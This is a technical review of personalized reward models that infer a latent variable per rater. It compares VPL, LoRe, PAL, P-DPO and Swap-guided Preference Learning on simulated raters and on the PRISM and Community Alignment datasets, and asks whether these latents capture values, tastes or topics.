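# Do rater-specific latent variables in reward models capture personal values?

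## What would it mean for a latent variable to capture values?

A reward model takes a prompt and an AI assistant's response and returns a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the assistant to produce responses that score higher. A standard reward model gives a response the same score whoever is reading it. Some newer ones add a rater latent, a vector (a list of numbers) that the model infers from one person's choices, so the same response can score high for one person and low for another. Researchers often present these vectors as a way of fitting AI systems to people's values, but a vector that helps predict choices could also capture several things besides values.

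### From choices to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person, the rater, preferred. To get from labels to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

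The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of +1 gives 73%, and a difference of +2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone therefore doesn't change any predicted choice. Likewise, a rater latent affects predicted choices only if it changes the difference between the two responses' rewards. A latent that raised a rater's rewards for all answers to medical questions by the same amount would not change that rater's predicted choices.

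Suppose response A is detailed and response B is brief. For a rater who likes detail, the reward difference is +1, so this rater picks A 73% of the time. A rater with the opposite taste has a difference of −1 and picks A 27% of the time. A pooled model is a reward model fitted to everyone's data with one score per response. If the two kinds of rater are equally common, A wins half of all comparisons, so the pooled model's best fit is a reward difference of zero and a prediction of 50%. This matches the overall rate but not the rate for either kind of rater. Reward models are usually evaluated by held-out pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the preferred response higher. On these pairs, the pooled model can do no better than chance. A model given each rater's taste would reach 73%, which is the maximum because each rater chooses against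 their own taste 27% of the time.

When the groups are unequal in size, the pooled model favours the larger one. If four raters in five like detail, A wins about 64% of comparisons, the fitted reward difference is about +0.57, and an assistant trained on that reward will give detailed answers to the remaining fifth too. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry model fitted over hidden differences of this kind ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. They give the example of an imaginary chatbot for college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The pooled reward therefore favours responses that omit the grant,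 which slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the information.

### Why researchers turned to rater latents

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI systems that serve people who disagree. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation as noise when it is signal. They add that many societies value room for competing perspectives for its own sake. They describe three ways a system can be pluralistic: it can present the full range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when steered to it, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. Rater latents belong mainly to the steering approach, with the perspective inferred from a person's choices instead of stated in words.

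The reward takes a second input, the rater's latent variable z, so the probability that the rater prefers A becomes σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)). In the example above, z could be a single number, +1 for the rater who likes detail and −1 for the one who does not. The architectures in use have more than one number per rater and infer them in different ways.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) leaves open what the latent variable z represents. The paper motivates its method with the range of social, moral and political values in human populations, but its example is a disagreement between people who want detailed answers and people who want concise ones. It says the latent could represent things as different as a person's lived experience or the style of response they would like. Siththaranjan and colleagues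 use the broader term "hidden context" for any information that affects the labels but that the reward model does not receive. This includes the rater's identity, the day of the week, the instructions the rater was following, and error. In their Pell Grant example, the hidden difference is income, which is a circumstance rather than a value.

### Four things a latent might hold

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and two possible replies, one wishing the person strength from their faith and the other reminding them that healing takes time. A rater who picks the religious reply here, and also picks religious replies about marriage or raising children, plausibly does so because of a religious commitment. A latent variable that predicted these choices because it encoded that commitment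 would capture a personal value.

The latent variable might instead capture a preference for a visible feature of the text, such as length. Below, "feature weight" means how much a rater's choices respond to one property of the response. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, estimated feature weights from the ratings of 1,396 people and found stable differences between raters, above all in the weight on length.

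A labelling habit is a pattern in how a rater assigns labels that doesn't depend on what the responses say. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention that raters might systematically favour the response on the left of the screen. If the data include the order in which the two responses appeared, a latent variable could capture which raters do this.

The latent could also reflect the prompts the rater saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and tend to like such detailed answers. When raters write their own prompts, expertise shapes both the questions and the preferences. A latent might then look like a profile of the person but contain little more than the fact that they ask about medicine.

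As a working definition, a personal value is a standing commitment about what matters that we would expect to persist over time and show across topics and wordings. This definition follows *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which draws on survey research to list signs of a genuine preference. Genuine preferences tend to stay stable over time, survive a rewording of the question, predict what people actually choose, and fit with their related attitudes.

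Those signs are necessary but not enough. Ghafouri and colleagues count tastes as genuine preferences alongside values, and a lifelong liking for bullet points would pass most of their tests. A habit of interpretation can be just as durable. They describe a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and therefore labels very consistently. A value differs from a taste or a habit of interpretation in what it is about. The religious rater cares about what the reply affirms, so the preference should survive when someone shortens or lengthens the religious reply, or rewrites it as a list.

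The boundary is still sometimes unclear. A rater who marks down every refusal may be irritated by a stock phrase, or may believe on principle that adults should get straight answers. It is impossible to tell which from ratings of refusals alone.

### The two main datasets

Much of the evidence on real people comes from two public datasets that record which rater gave each label. For one of these, PRISM, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in late 2023. They were born in 75 countries but live in fewer; Chen and colleagues count 35 countries of residence among the people they analysed. Participants answered a survey about their background, described their values in their own words, and gave their stated priorities by rating how important various attributes of AI responses were to them on a 0–100 scale. Most agreed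 that factual answers matter (the mean was about 89), but the item on values averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so participants disagreed about whether an AI model should reflect their values.

The participants then held conversations, typically six each. Some were about anything they liked, some about a subject tied to their values, and some about a subject that divides their community. Participants wrote the opening prompts. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each one, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Two ratings under the same prompt yield a preference pair. To limit the influence of length, the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer.

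Participants chose their own prompts, so person and topic are partly confounded. For instance, older participants discussed elections and travel more than younger ones did. Kirk and colleagues also looked for near-identical prompts from different people. One of the clusters they found, around "Does God exist?", included seven religious and seven irreligious participants. People's preferences still differed within such clusters, which is some evidence that topic does not fully explain them. But a cluster of fourteen people is small, and the differences within it could concern style as easily as belief.

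Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the second dataset, Community Alignment, with paid raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters picked one of four responses, which the researchers generated to differ more than a model's ordinary answers do. Some opening prompts came from the raters and others from the researchers, who showed the same prompt and responses to many people so that raters can be compared on the same prompt. For 44% of the comparisons, raters also explained their choice in writing.

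| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons (one prompt with its set of responses) | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Median comparisons per rater | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment as a 15,000-participant study. Those participants took part in a survey separate from the preference dataset, which has far fewer raters. Zhang and colleagues report both in the same paper. The polling firm YouGov recruited the survey participants, who chose among replies that the researchers had curated by hand to represent opposing values.

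### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

The statement that a reward model captures personal values can mean any of the following:

1. The model uses the latent, so that changing the latent changes the scores.
2. The latent predicts the rater's choices better than a pooled model does.
3. It does so beyond observable properties, meaning anything computable from the prompt and response without knowing the rater, such as topic, length, lists or refusal language.
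4. What the latent adds is a value.

A latent variable can change a model's scores without improving its predictions of raters' choices. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a model to Community Alignment in which each rater's weights combine a part common to everyone and a personal part. In 13 of 1,000 fits of the simplest version, the personal part was large enough to reverse every choice the model predicted for that rater, so it certainly affected the scores. Yet when the researchers set all personal parts to zero, held-out accuracy across the versions they tried changed by 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. The personal part can fit chance patterns in a rater's training pairs that do not recur in new pairs.

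Where a rater-specific latent does improve prediction, the gain may come from properties that anyone could see in the text. Against a weak pooled model, a latent can improve prediction by learning patterns that require no knowledge of the rater. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that personal information improved the prediction of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved it by 1.11 points. In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment with 530 of the original PRISM participants, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note that prompts already sort people loosely by preference. A model trained on everyone's data can therefore learn to answer medical questions the way people who ask them prefer. A latent may also capture something individual, such as one rater's dislike of long answers. That is real personalisation and could be useful to the rater, but a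 feature weight on length would capture the same preference.

If a latent still improves predictions after a researcher controls for topic, length, formatting and refusals, what remains could be a value. It could also be a habit of favouring the left-hand response, or a taste for some quality of tone that nobody measured. Researchers also need judgement in choosing controls, because mentions of faith can be computed from the text just as length can. Controlling for each rater's response to religious language will remove a religious rater's value along with matters of style, so a latent that stops improving predictions under those controls may still have captured a value.

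Calling the remainder a value requires a different kind of evidence, showing that the preference lasts, reappears in other topics, and agrees with what the person says or does elsewhere. Agreement with a person's own words is not enough. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. Their relative priorities in the survey did not predict that weight. The weight on length therefore differs stably between people and matches what they ask for, but it is still a taste in how answers look.

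Even when a latent adds nothing to prediction, raters may hold strong and differing values that they could not express by choosing among the available responses. Zhang and colleagues make this point with their example of the grieving user. If the models never write the religious reply, a rater who would have chosen it has to pick among secular ones, and the data don't record that rater's religious commitment.

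## How do reward models learn a latent variable for each rater?

Researchers use two main methods to infer a rater's latent variable from that rater's choices. Some train a second neural network, called an encoder, that takes the rater's labelled pairs as input and outputs the latent. Others give each rater a short list of adjustable numbers and fit them to that rater's labels, much like regression coefficients. The method affects what information the latent can contain.

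### Inferring the latent with an encoder

Variational Preference Learning (VPL), the method that Poddar and colleagues published in 2024, uses an encoder. For language models it works in four steps:

1. A pretrained language model turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
2. For every pair that the rater has already labelled, a small network combines the two responses' embeddings and the label into one vector.
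3. An attention layer, which computes weighted combinations of its inputs, merges these vectors. The result is a probability distribution over z, in the form of a multivariate Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions).
4. The model draws a value of z from this distribution and joins it to the embedding of a new response. Another network turns the two into a reward, r(s, z), where s stands for a prompt together with a response.

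The encoder outputs a distribution because a few labels are not enough to determine a rater's preferences precisely. In the language experiments, it inferred this distribution from between one and eight labelled pairs. The spread of the distribution indicates how uncertain the model is about the rater, and Poddar and colleagues used it to choose the most informative questions. In simulated robot tasks, the model reached the same performance with half as many questions when they were chosen this way.

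The encoder takes both the texts of the pairs and the labels as input. Suppose two raters always choose the more detailed response, but one asks about medicine and the other about cooking. The encoder can give them different latents because the texts differ, even though their labels show the same preference. So when raters write their own prompts, z can encode information about topics that is unrelated to how the rater chose.

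One of Poddar and colleagues' experiments suggests that the encoder didn't recognise raters by their prompts in their own data. They flipped some of the labels that went into the encoder at test time and left the texts unchanged. VPL still beat the pooled model with a quarter of the labels flipped, but did no better with half flipped, when the labels were pure noise. An encoder that recognised raters by their prompts should have kept some of its advantage. But these were simulated raters answering questions from a small fixed set, so the prompts revealed little about them, whereas PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts.

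### The evidence lower bound

Training VPL is harder than training a pooled model because z is unknown. Let A and B be the two responses and c the rater's choice. The probability of the choice is an average over all the values that z might take:

p(c | A, B) = ∫ p(c | A, B, z) p(z) dz

The prior, p(z), is the distribution that the model assumes for latents before it has any labels from a rater. The other factor is the Bradley-Terry probability, which is σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)) when the rater chose A. With a neural network for r, the integral is too hard to compute. Poddar and colleagues instead maximise a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, known as the evidence lower bound. If D is the set of pairs that the rater has labelled and q(z | D) is the encoder's output, then

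log p(c | A, B) ≥ E[log p(c | A, B, z)] − KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over values of z drawn from q(z | D). Training averages the right-hand side over raters and pairs, and adjusts the encoder and the reward network together to make it as large as possible.

The first term measures how probable the rater's actual choices are, given latents drawn from the encoder's output. Maximizing it trains the encoder to put into z whatever helps predict those choices, whether that is a value or a taste for long answers.

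The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's output distribution is from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as the encoder's distribution for a rater narrows or shifts away from the prior. Subtracting it discourages the model from assigning a rater an extreme latent based on only a few labels. It also keeps different raters' latents in the same region, so a z drawn from the prior still yields a sensible reward.

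The two terms trade off against each other. In the earlier example of raters who like detail or brevity, a pooled model gives every choice a probability of 50%, which is a log-probability of −0.69. A model given the rater's taste averages −0.58, a gain of 0.11 per choice. If the two types are equally common, a latent that separates them completely has an average divergence from the prior of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so it raises the bound only if it helps to predict at least seven choices. When the gain is too small, the encoder can do best by returning the prior for every rater, a failure known as posterior collapse.

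Poddar and colleagues found another problem when they trained policies on these rewards. Choices reveal only differences in reward, and the learned rewards had very different scales for different values of z. They replaced the raw reward with the response's average probability of being preferred to other responses, given z. This is the Borda count computed for one rater instead of the whole population.

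### Fitting weights on shared rewards

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do without an encoder. Their low-rank model contains a small number of basis rewards that all raters share, and each rater's reward is a weighted average of them:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here x is the prompt, y the response and u the rater. The embedding e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, which stays fixed. The matrix V turns the embedding into B basis rewards, where B is between 2 and 50. The rater latent w_u is a list of B non-negative weights that sum to one.

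Training fits V and every rater's weights together, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss. It averages the loss within each rater before summing across raters, so someone who labelled 200 pairs counts no more than someone who labelled 20. For a new rater, LoRe keeps V fixed and fits only the weights. VPL computes a new rater's latent in one pass through the encoder and can't refit it. Bose and colleagues suggest this is why VPL improved little in their tests when a new rater supplied more labels, while LoRe kept improving.

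LoRe requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which limits the differences between raters that it can represent. Suppose there is only one basis reward, and it is higher for more detailed responses. Every rater must then have a weight of 1, so LoRe is simply a pooled model. If the weights only had to be non-negative, one rater could have a weight of 0.5 and another a weight of 2, and their preferences for detail would differ in strength. Representing a rater who prefers brevity would still require a negative weight, such as −1.

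LoRe can represent the two opposite raters if it learns a second basis reward that is the reverse of the first. The rater who likes detail then has weights (1, 0), the one who likes brevity has (0, 1), and someone indifferent has (0.5, 0.5). A rater's reward difference between two responses is a weighted average of the differences in the basis rewards, so if every basis reward is higher for response A, the model must predict that every rater prefers A. Representing k independent tastes that can each run in either direction takes k + 1 basis rewards under LoRe, only one more than with unrestricted weights. However, a zero weight in LoRe doesn't mean indifference, and no single weight shows whether a rater likes or dislikes something.

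LoRe fits the weights to the labels, so unlike in VPL, the prompts don't directly affect the latent. Only the difference between the two responses' embeddings affects the fit, so anything the embeddings share cancels out. The prompts can still affect the latent indirectly, because a rater who compares only medical answers provides evidence only about the weights that matter for medical answers.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed nearly the same design at about the same time. A rater's reward is

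r_h(x, y) = φ₁(x, y) w_h1 + … + φ_d(x, y) w_hd,

where h is the rater and the φs are learned "reward features" that everyone shares. Unlike in LoRe, the weights can be any real numbers, so one feature is enough for raters with opposite tastes. They also train the whole language model to produce the features, whereas Bose and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of fixed embeddings. Fitting a new rater's weights is then ordinary logistic regression.

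Barreto and colleagues suggest reading each feature as a criterion that people use and each weight as how much a rater values that criterion. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this reading, because replacing the features with mixtures of them and adjusting all the weights to compensate can give exactly the same rewards. Which version contains the criteria that people actually use can't be determined from the labels.

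They also proved a result about how to collect the data. With m raters and n labels from each, the gap between a model's error in training and its error across the population is, with high probability and for large m, at most about

√(2 ln(2/δ) · (W/n + D)/m),

where δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, W is how much the loss varies within a rater and D is how much the average loss varies between raters. More labels per rater reduce only the first part, while more raters reduce both. For a fixed total number of labels, the bound is smallest with one label each from as many raters as possible. That advice applies to learning what raters share. Estimating one person's weights still takes several labels from that person.

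### Ideal points and user tokens

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, start from the ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950. It places responses and raters in the same space, and a rater prefers whichever response lies closer to their own ideal point. In the first version of PAL, the reward is

r_i(s) = −‖f(s) − f(a_i)‖², with a_i = w_i1 p₁ + … + w_iK p_K.

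The points p₁ to p_K are prototypes that all raters share, and f is a learned network that determines which responses count as similar. As in LoRe, each rater's weights are non-negative and sum to one. Suppose the space represents only length, and the prototypes lie at 50 and 200 words. A rater who weights the two equally has an ideal length of 125 words, and prefers a 120-word answer to one of 40 or 300 words. A reward that is linear in length can't represent this preference, because it always favours either the shortest or the longest answer.

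The second version makes the rater's ideal depend on the prompt, so a rater can want brevity for factual questions and warmth for personal ones. Each prototype is a function of the prompt, and the reward measures how well the response matches the rater's mixture of prototypes. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their formula, with a particular way of computing the basis rewards.

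Mixtures reduce the number of labels each rater has to supply. Chen, Chen and colleagues proved, for a linear version of the model, that this number grows with the number of prototypes rather than the much larger size of the embedding, provided there are enough raters to learn the shared part. But PAL can't represent a new rater whose tastes lie outside the range the prototypes span, as Chen, Chen and colleagues acknowledge. LoRe has the same limitation.

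Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, put the latent inside the language model itself. Their method, P-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward is implicit in how much more probable training makes a response:

r_i(x, y) = β log [π(y | x, e_i) / π₀(y | x)]

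Here π₀ is the model before preference training, π is the model after it, and β is a constant. The rater latent, e_i, is a set of learned embeddings that have the same format as word embeddings but don't correspond to actual words. The model receives these "user tokens" before the prompt. Li and colleagues used ten tokens per rater in their simulations.

In one version, each rater's tokens are a common set plus a personal offset. In another, they are e_i = V · w_i, where V holds K shared sets of tokens and w_i holds the rater's weights on them. This resembles LoRe's mixture, but the weights can be negative and the resulting tokens pass through the entire language model. The same tokens can have different effects on different prompts, so the model is more flexible but the latent is harder to interpret.

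A new rater with no labels gets a generic set of tokens. To train this set, Li and colleagues compute the loss twice for each pair, once with the rater's own tokens and once with the generic ones, and take a weighted sum. With the generic tokens, the model then behaves roughly like one trained with ordinary DPO.

### Results with simulated raters

Most of the early evidence came from raters whose differences the researchers had designed. Poddar and colleagues ran all their VPL experiments this way, using GPT-2 and Llama 2, both long superseded. In their simplest test, two simulated users ranked four kinds of pet. They agreed on the best and the worst but disagreed about the order of the middle two. On the pairs they disagreed about, VPL was 100% accurate and the pooled model was 63% accurate.

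For a harder test, Poddar and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response on several attributes. One simulated user always preferred the response with the higher helpfulness score, and the other always preferred the one with the higher honesty score. With GPT-2, VPL predicted 74.8% of their choices and the pooled model predicted 49.8%. With Llama 2, the figures were 76.4% and 47.2%. The pooled model was bound to do badly because they had removed the pairs on which the two users agreed. With four simulated users, who agreed on some pairs, VPL's lead was smaller (61.5% against 53.5%).

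Barreto and colleagues simulated a much more varied population. They defined 13 properties that a program can compute from the text, such as the response's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated rater liked or disliked each property, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model was not given these properties and learned its own features. With ten labels from each of 500 new raters, it correctly predicted about 70% of their choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. When Barreto and colleagues reproduced VPL's test as closely as they could, the two methods performed about equally, at 61.6% and 61.5%.

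These results show that rater latents can recover individual differences from a modest number of labels. In Barreto and colleagues' test, though, the differences were all in observable properties. A weight on each of the 13 properties would have described every rater perfectly.

The same is true of the test that Li and colleagues built from TL;DR, a dataset in which paid workers compared summaries of Reddit posts. They kept ten workers' identities but replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. After training, P-DPO produced long summaries for the seven and empty responses for the three. An empty response is the best possible answer for someone who always prefers the shorter text. The training data contained no empty responses, so the latent had captured the length rule and the model had extrapolated from it. The model had also discarded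 everything else that makes a summary useful, because the labels depended only on length.

Chen, Chen and colleagues compared PAL with P-DPO on the same length-based variant of TL;DR. For raters in the training data, PAL reached 92.8%, P-DPO 91.0% and ordinary DPO 58.9%. For new raters, PAL reached 91.6% and P-DPO 55.3%, which the paper's summary describes as a 36% improvement. This gap arose because PAL received ten labels from each new rater, while P-DPO, which as designed has no step for learning from a new rater's labels, used its generic tokens for all of them.

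Li and colleagues also treated six preference profiles as users, including a preference for concise answers and one for unfriendly answers, and used GPT-4 to supply the labels. GPT-4 then judged P-DPO's answers better than those of ordinary DPO 91% of the time on average, and better than those of a model with the profile written in its prompt 70% of the time. Chen, Chen and colleagues added red or blue filters to pictures for two groups, one that liked red and one that liked blue. With equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, PAL predicted 95.2% of the choices, compared with 75.4% for the pooled model.

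Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on simulated users from PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten existing reward models score each response. Each user's taste was a weighted average of the ten scores. In the most diverse setting, LoRe reached 93.8%, against 86.4% for the pooled model, 86.5% for VPL and 85.7% for PAL. This comparison suits LoRe unusually well because the simulated users' weights were non-negative and summed to one, exactly as LoRe assumes.

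Barreto and colleagues also used reward models as raters, training on all but one and then adapting to the one left out. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. Each of these raters averages over many people, so Barreto and colleagues expected a greater advantage with individuals. They may be right, but individuals are also less consistent than averages, and the experiment doesn't test which effect is larger.

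### Results with real people

Chen, Chen and colleagues applied PAL to Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real people's choices between generated images. PAL correctly predicted 70.0% of choices, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model trained on the same data. This gain isn't evidence that personalisation helped, because PAL already beat the earlier model with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same reward. The researchers suspected that the data contained little individual variation because raters had strict instructions and a few people supplied a large share of the labels.

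Li and colleagues trained P-DPO on PRISM, with Llama 3 8B as the base model. Real participants provided the labels, but GPT-4o did the evaluation. It was given each participant's background, stated priorities and feedback, and role-played that person to choose between answers from P-DPO and ordinary DPO. P-DPO won between 62% and 66% of these comparisons. Both models received the participants' descriptions of themselves, so Li and colleagues attributed the difference to preferences that the participants hadn't put into words.

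There are several reasons to doubt that conclusion. The test covered only 76 answers for 20 people, which leaves a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. Ten of the 20 people were not in the training data, and P-DPO used its generic tokens for them, so their results can't reflect a personal latent. When Li and colleagues removed the written descriptions and used only the tokens, the win rate on the same 20 people fell to 51%. It was 65% in a sample of 70 people, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

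Bose and colleagues tested this more directly by measuring held-out pairwise accuracy on real people's choices. They used the original TL;DR labels from 40 workers and data from 1,286 PRISM participants. In both datasets, half of the raters helped train the shared part of the model. The other half were new to it and supplied a few labels for fitting their latents.

| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%), from Bose and colleagues | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
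|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 100 labels per training rater | 60.0 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| TL;DR, 150 labels per training rater | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| PRISM, raters in the training data | 64.0 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 71.0 |
| PRISM, new raters | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the pooled model halved, from 5.6 points to 2.8, when each training rater supplied 150 labels instead of 100. Each rater had labelled about 4,000 pairs, and Bose and colleagues set aside half of those for training. With 150 labels per rater, the pooled model learned from 3,000 pairs, though some 40,000 were available. Part of LoRe's advantage may come from making better use of few labels, and a pooled model trained on all 40,000 or so pairs might have closed more of the gap.

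The most striking result about real people in these papers comes from PRISM, where LoRe predicted new raters' choices ten points better than the pooled model did, after seeing fewer than four labels from each rater. VPL and PAL both did worse than the pooled model on the same people, although Bose and colleagues did not retune their training settings for PRISM. LoRe's ten-point gain needs particular caution because it is far larger than the 0.13-point gain that Chen, Zheng and Zhu later found from using personal information in the same dataset, and because LoRe's released preprocessing code contains a fault.

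## Does the reward model use the latent variable?

In Bose and colleagues' tests on real people, VPL twice predicted choices slightly less well than a pooled model. A model of this kind can fail to beat a pooled model because it has stopped using the latent variable, which is called posterior collapse. The architecture still includes the vector, but the model gives a response the same score for every rater. When this happens, even the weakest of the four claims, that the model uses the latent variable at all, is false.

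### Why a model drops the latent

VPL's training objective penalises moving a rater's z away from the prior, so collapse is more likely when each rater supplies too few labels for the gain in fit to outweigh the penalty. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in federated learning, where each person's data stay on their own device and may include only a few preference pairs.

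The other cause is that the reward network also receives the full text of the prompt and response. If raters agree on nine pairs in ten, the text alone can predict most labels. Early in training the encoder's output is close to noise, so the reward network predicts better if it gives z little weight. Changes in z then barely affect the loss, and the encoder gets almost no signal to improve from. Koo and colleagues had a similar problem with Qwen-2 0.5B, a small language model whose own outputs already strongly favoured one response. During training they randomly removed those outputs in half of the cases, so that the prediction had to come from z.

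Collapse can be the best solution or a point where training gets stuck. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) shows that in a linear model, collapse is a local optimum only when it is also the best solution. Larger networks can get stuck. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) describes collapse as a degenerate local optimum and recommends changing the penalty's weight gradually during training. A weaker penalty should prevent collapse when collapse is the best solution, but it may not help when training gets stuck.

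### The inverted-label test

Kim and Kim (2026) believe their paper, *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the first to report posterior collapse in preference learning. They started with Pets, the dataset from Poddar and colleagues' simplest experiment. Its two types of simulated rater both like birds best and rabbits least, and disagree only about the order of dogs and cats. Every response answers the same prompt.

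Their test swaps the chosen and rejected responses in every pair a rater has labelled, leaving the texts unchanged. The encoder then infers a latent for an imaginary rater who made the opposite choice every time. If z depends on the rater's choices, this latent should differ from the real rater's.

Kim and Kim ran this test throughout VPL's training with two language models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the means of the two latents started close together and moved apart until one was roughly the negative of the other. Their variances stayed about the same. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the two latents ended up with identical means and variances, so the encoder's output no longer depended on what the rater had chosen.

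VPL with the 8B model still predicted 75.3% of choices on Pets, against 60.7% for the pooled model. A model that doesn't use z shouldn't have a lead that large. The paper gives two different penalty weights for Pets, so the accuracy figures and the inverted-label results may come from different training runs. With the 3B model, VPL predicted 99.7% of choices.

Pets has a single prompt, so topic can't affect the outcome. The test is harder to interpret when raters write their own prompts. A latent that recorded only a rater's topics would stay the same when the labels were inverted, as a collapsed latent would, even though the reward network might be using it heavily. So a latent that doesn't change may not have collapsed, but it doesn't reflect the rater's choices.

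### Swap-guided Preference Learning

Kim and Kim used what they saw in the working run to design Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), which makes three changes to VPL.

The first is an extra training loss that pushes the encoder towards the mirrored pattern:

L = ½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance of the rater's latent, μ′ and ℓ′ are those of the inverted rater, and η is a constant. The loss is zero when μ and μ′ point in opposite directions (cosine −1) and ℓ and ℓ′ point in the same direction (cosine 1).

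The second change replaces VPL's single bell curve with a distribution that can have several peaks. SPL draws from the bell curve and passes the draw through an inverse autoregressive flow, a series of steps that each shift and rescale its numbers. An additional encoder output controls these steps. SPL computes this output for the rater (c) and for the inverted rater (c′). The shifts are controlled by (c − c′)/2, which changes sign when the labels are inverted, and the rescaling by (c + c′)/2, which stays the same.

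SPL's third change is to use z in the reward network to rescale and shift each number in the response's embedding, rather than joining z to the embedding. This is meant to give a clear latent a large effect and an uncertain one a small effect.

For a harder test, Kim and Kim used Poddar and colleagues' simulated raters from UltraFeedback, each of whom judges responses by GPT-4's scores on one attribute. One dataset had raters who judged by helpfulness or honesty, and the other added raters who judged by instruction-following or truthfulness. The encoder received up to eight pairs per rater and produced a latent with 1,024 dimensions. To detect collapse, they counted active units, which are dimensions whose mean varies noticeably from rater to rater.

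| Held-out pairwise accuracy (%), from Kim and Kim | Pets | Two types | Active units | Four types | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, pooled | 57.5 | 62.3 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B, VPL | 99.7 | 62.4 | 88% | 57.0 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SPL | 100.0 | 63.3 | 93% | 61.6 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pooled | 60.7 | 62.6 | – | 57.4 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VPL | 75.3 | 62.7 | 91% | 57.1 | 0% |
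| Llama 3.1 8B, SPL | 100.0 | 63.7 | 97% | 62.2 | 96% |

With four types, VPL collapsed completely in both models and was no more accurate than the pooled model. Poddar and colleagues reported an eight-point lead for VPL with four simulated users and older language models, so VPL's success seems to depend heavily on the setup. SPL was four to five points more accurate than the pooled model.

The penalty on z is unlikely to explain these collapses. Kim and Kim multiplied it by a weight between 0.0000003 and 0.00003, and VPL collapsed on the four-type data at every weight they tried. At the middle weight, the penalty for a latent that separates four equally common types could be as little as 0.000004, which almost any improvement in prediction would outweigh. With two types, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight but not at the middle one, whereas too strong a penalty would cause the opposite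 pattern. Training that gets stuck is a better explanation, although their settings already included a schedule that raised and lowered the penalty.

The two-type results show a different failure. About 90% of VPL's latent dimensions varied between raters, but this variation didn't improve the predictions, and VPL's accuracy was within 0.2 points of the pooled model's. SPL gained about one point here with both language models. That gain is small for a test set of some 6,000 examples, where the margin of error on a single accuracy figure is about 1.2 points.

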